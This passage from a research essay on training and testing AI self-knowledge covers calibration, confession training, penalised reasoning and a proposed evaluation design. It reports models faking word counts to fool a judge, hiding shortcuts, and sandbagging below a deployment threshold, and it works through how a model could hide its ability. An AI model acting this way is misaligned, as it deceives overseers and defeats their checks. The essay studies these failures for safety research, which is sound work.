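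Part of the gain may come from the model learning to state information it already had. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing on the main test. Yet the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the new reward. Kim and Moon's models also left such information unstated. In a separate experiment on mathematics, however, answer probabilities had an AUC of only 0.52, while training with the new reward brought stated confidence to 0.67. In that case, the reward seems to have taught the model something its answer probabilities did not already contain.

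The model trained only for right answers remained poorly calibrated even when the researchers told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the main test fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The reward applies only to a model's judgment of its own answer after giving it. A model can also earn much of this reward without learning anything specific to itself. For example, a missing paragraph makes a question harder for any model, so a model can lower its confidence when it detects the gap.

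### Credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Ordinary marking gives the model that guesses the higher score, 64 to 60.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. In remarks published by the software company Arize, Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, proposed 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that a user requires. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores +0.2, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being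 right is above 75%. The guesser's 36 wrong answers would lower its score to −44, while the cautious model would keep its 60 points. Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is equivalent to setting t at 0.5.

Marking like this first affects disclosure, because it stops punishing a model for admitting ignorance it could already report. It gives the model a reason to develop better access but does not supply the information. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has no idea which ones. At a threshold of 75%, it would score −60 by answering everything, so its best policy is to decline every question and score zero. Poor access would make the model useless on this test, but not dishonest.

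Some gaps in a model's knowledge are also unavoidable. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, for example. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model could still learn that it doesn't know these dates, so limits on its knowledge of the world need not limit its self-knowledge as much.

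Giving a model credit for abstaining also rewards only the first kind of self-knowledge. This is a coarser test than asking for a probability, because the model only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above the threshold.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method aimed more directly at disclosure. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing any reward for the answer.

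In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though these didn't match the real counts, apparently to satisfy a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong. As training against this weak judge continued, the judge became worse at catching violations in the answers. The confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

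Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a judge that a model can fool in one task might still be useful for training honesty in another. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can prove an admission by pointing to the trick it used. If the judge accepts such proof more than half the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward than denying it. This advantage would shrink if models became so good at hiding faults that judges accepted nearly every denial.

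OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and failing to confess. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. The model would have hidden or missed 5.5% of its violations if it broke instructions in 80% of its answers, and 22% if it broke them in 20%.

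OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Training had made the model willing to report the mistakes it noticed, and the remaining failures were mostly ones it had missed. This is what we would expect if disclosure can improve while access stays the same.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of this training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the model became much more likely to state that it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

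One test seemed to show the opposite. The model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these responses as borderline. Still, a judge can check a model's account of what it did against the transcript, but its account of why it did so is an introspective report, whose truth depends on what happened inside the model.

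On several tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the model's confession also did worse than one that read its reasoning. That may be due more to the confession format than to the model's access to what influenced it, since the model is asked about instructions and not about influences. As Barak and colleagues point out, a model may answer the questions it is asked honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

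OpenAI's judge works without an answer key and rewards accounts it rates as complete and well supported. A judge that sees only text can check a reported word count against that text, but it can reward a claim about an internal state only for sounding plausible. Such training could therefore make introspective reports more fluent and confident without making them more accurate.

### When a penalty teaches silence

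In a small run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too, which is in effect the opposite of confession training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

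Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned), there were 126 by the end (46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned). Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, although the model still mentioned most of the shortcuts it took.

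The result mainly concerns disclosure, because the penalty applied to what the model wrote and did not reduce the information it had about what it was doing. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout.

The model's access to what it did may still have changed. A model that reasons in writing uses its own text as a kind of memory, so if it stops writing "this is a shortcut", it may be less able to use that fact later. Researchers could check by asking the model in a separate, unpenalised reply whether it had cheated. Accurate admissions would show that it still had access and had only stopped writing about the shortcut.

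### Trained denials

Developers also influence what models say about their inner lives. For *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) held 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 with each. DeTure first asked the model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote the piece, described the quality of its thinking and rated it on 16 scales, one of which ran from "simulated" to "authentic".

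The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having inner experience in 18.0%. The rates varied greatly by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied each 82–95% of the time, and Meta's Llama models almost never denied either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in only 5% of conversations, but it gave a denial in 85% when asked about its thinking.

DeTure attributes these patterns to company policy. That is plausible, since differences in access would hardly explain why some developers' models almost always deny while others' almost never do. But DeTure did not train any models, and models from the same developer also share data and methods, which could explain the patterns too. The study measures how often models make denials, not how often the denials are false, because nobody knows whether a model has experiences. Denials of preferences are also hard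 to check, since a model that picks a prompt when told to may have had no lasting preference.

When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, the model reported injected concepts more often. This increase is stronger evidence that training can suppress introspective reports, because the researchers knew which reports were true.

DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe its inner states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. That would follow if disclosure were a single disposition, but the study does not test the claim. DeTure proposes a test that would train models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and check whether their other self-reports change.

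### Two replies to the argument

Willingness to disclose may generalise even if access does not. In OpenAI's confession tests, the model admitted most of its violations even though the tests differed from the training data. DeTure cites evidence that dishonesty can generalise too. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave misaligned replies to about 20% of unrelated questions. If a model has one broad tendency to be candid, training it to admit that it broke instructions could also make it more willing to admit its weaknesses.

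This reply weakens the conclusion that success on one kind justifies trust only in that kind. A developer with a well-trained model could reasonably expect fewer deliberate concealments everywhere. But a candid model that has misjudged its weaknesses will sincerely give a wrong account of them, and users may believe it more readily because it has been frank about other things. GPT-5.1 also responded differently to two questions about itself, which suggests that disclosure can depend heavily on the topic.

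The other reply is that developers could build a common ability by training models on several kinds of report together. Steyvers and colleagues got some of their best results by training models both to state confidence and to compare questions. If joint training taught a model to use one internal estimate for many kinds of report, the premise of poor transfer would hold only for models trained on one kind at a time. Damani and colleagues similarly suggest that their method may generalise well because the same model solves the problem and judges the solution, so both tasks can use the same representations.

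Joint training could, however, produce four separate skills that all score well on the tests the model trained for. To show a common ability, a developer would have to train the model on three kinds of self-knowledge and find that it also improved on the fourth. Even then, a shared procedure could not supply information that the model lacks.

### A separate test for each kind

An evaluation of honesty training should score each kind of self-knowledge separately. Li and colleagues already publish separate scores for confidence and knowledge limits in AwarenessBench, although their overall score averages these with many other measures. The following design uses open-weight models so that it can include concept injection.

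| Kind | Task | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one's own answer | State confidence in each of 1,000 answers | AUC and ECE | Forecasts based on other models' results |
| Placement | Predict which of two equally accurate models will be right, on 400 questions that only one gets right | Share of correct choices | 50% |
| Knowing one's weaknesses | Forecast accuracy on 30 kinds of task | Correlation of residuals | The same score with another model's forecasts |
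| Introspective report | Say whether an experimenter injected a concept, and which of ten it was | Detection, identification and false alarms | Claims about injections into another model |

On the placement test, 400 questions would give a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a modest ability from guessing. The test of weaknesses would be less precise because 30 kinds of task give only 30 points for the correlation. It would therefore need many models.

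Researchers would compare seven versions of each model: the original, four trained on one kind of self-knowledge each, one trained on all four kinds, and a control trained on the same material with the correct replies shuffled. Training on any one kind should improve all four scores if self-knowledge is one capacity, but mainly the score for that kind if it is several. If training instead made the model more willing to disclose, it would report more weaknesses and more injections, but its false alarms would rise along with its correct reports. Three further versions, each trained on confidence and a different two of placement, weaknesses and introspective reports, could then show whether joint training improves the kind left out.

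Researchers should run each test twice to separate access from disclosure, once with the model replying as usual and once with it replying in a confession that cannot affect its reward for the task. If accuracy rises in the confession, the model had information that it was not stating. If accuracy stays low, researchers can train a classifier on the model's activations to check whether the information is there. They can then briefly train the model on the form of the reply to help show whether it can use the information, since a model that already has access should need only a few examples.

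Barak and colleagues note that a model confessing can draw on the activations from its original answer, and they ask whether it would be less accurate about another model's answer. If it were equally accurate about both, its confessions would probably rest on reading the transcript rather than on privileged access.

### The case against training self-knowledge

Better self-knowledge could also make a model better at deceiving its developers. Suppose a model aims to score just under 50 on a 100-question test to avoid crossing a safety threshold. If it correctly estimates that it gets 80% of such questions right, it can answer 61 properly, deliberately get the other 39 wrong, and score about 49. If it wrongly estimates 60%, it will answer 81 or 82 properly and score about 65, revealing much of the ability it was trying to hide. A model that can also tell which questions it would get right could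 choose mistakes that look natural.

Training can also make self-reports weaker evidence. An unexpected admission may reveal something about the model, but once a developer rewards that kind of report, it may reflect only what the reward favoured. Google's accidental penalty shows how quickly pressure on what a model says can make its words stop matching its behaviour. A reward for admissions could likewise lead a model to admit to things that never happened.

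An outside tool may be able to help distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones without giving the model more self-knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge a model's answers. On mathematics, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for a model trained to state its own confidence. However, a classifier requires a second large model, and this one lost most of its advantage outside mathematics. On unfamiliar subjects, its AUC fell to 0.55, below the 0.60 of the model that stated its own confidence.

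These objections apply more to some of the four kinds of self-knowledge than to others. Calibrated confidence clearly benefits users, and its risks come mainly from models already disposed to mislead. Training models to monitor their internal states is less obviously useful, and developers are less able to check the resulting reports. A developer can train calibration without self-monitoring if the kinds are separate, but has less freedom to choose between them if they are one capacity.

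Models can develop self-knowledge even when developers don't train them for it. OLMo, for example, learned to detect injected concepts without being rewarded for introspection. A developer that objects to self-aware models therefore has as much reason to run these tests as one that wants to build them.
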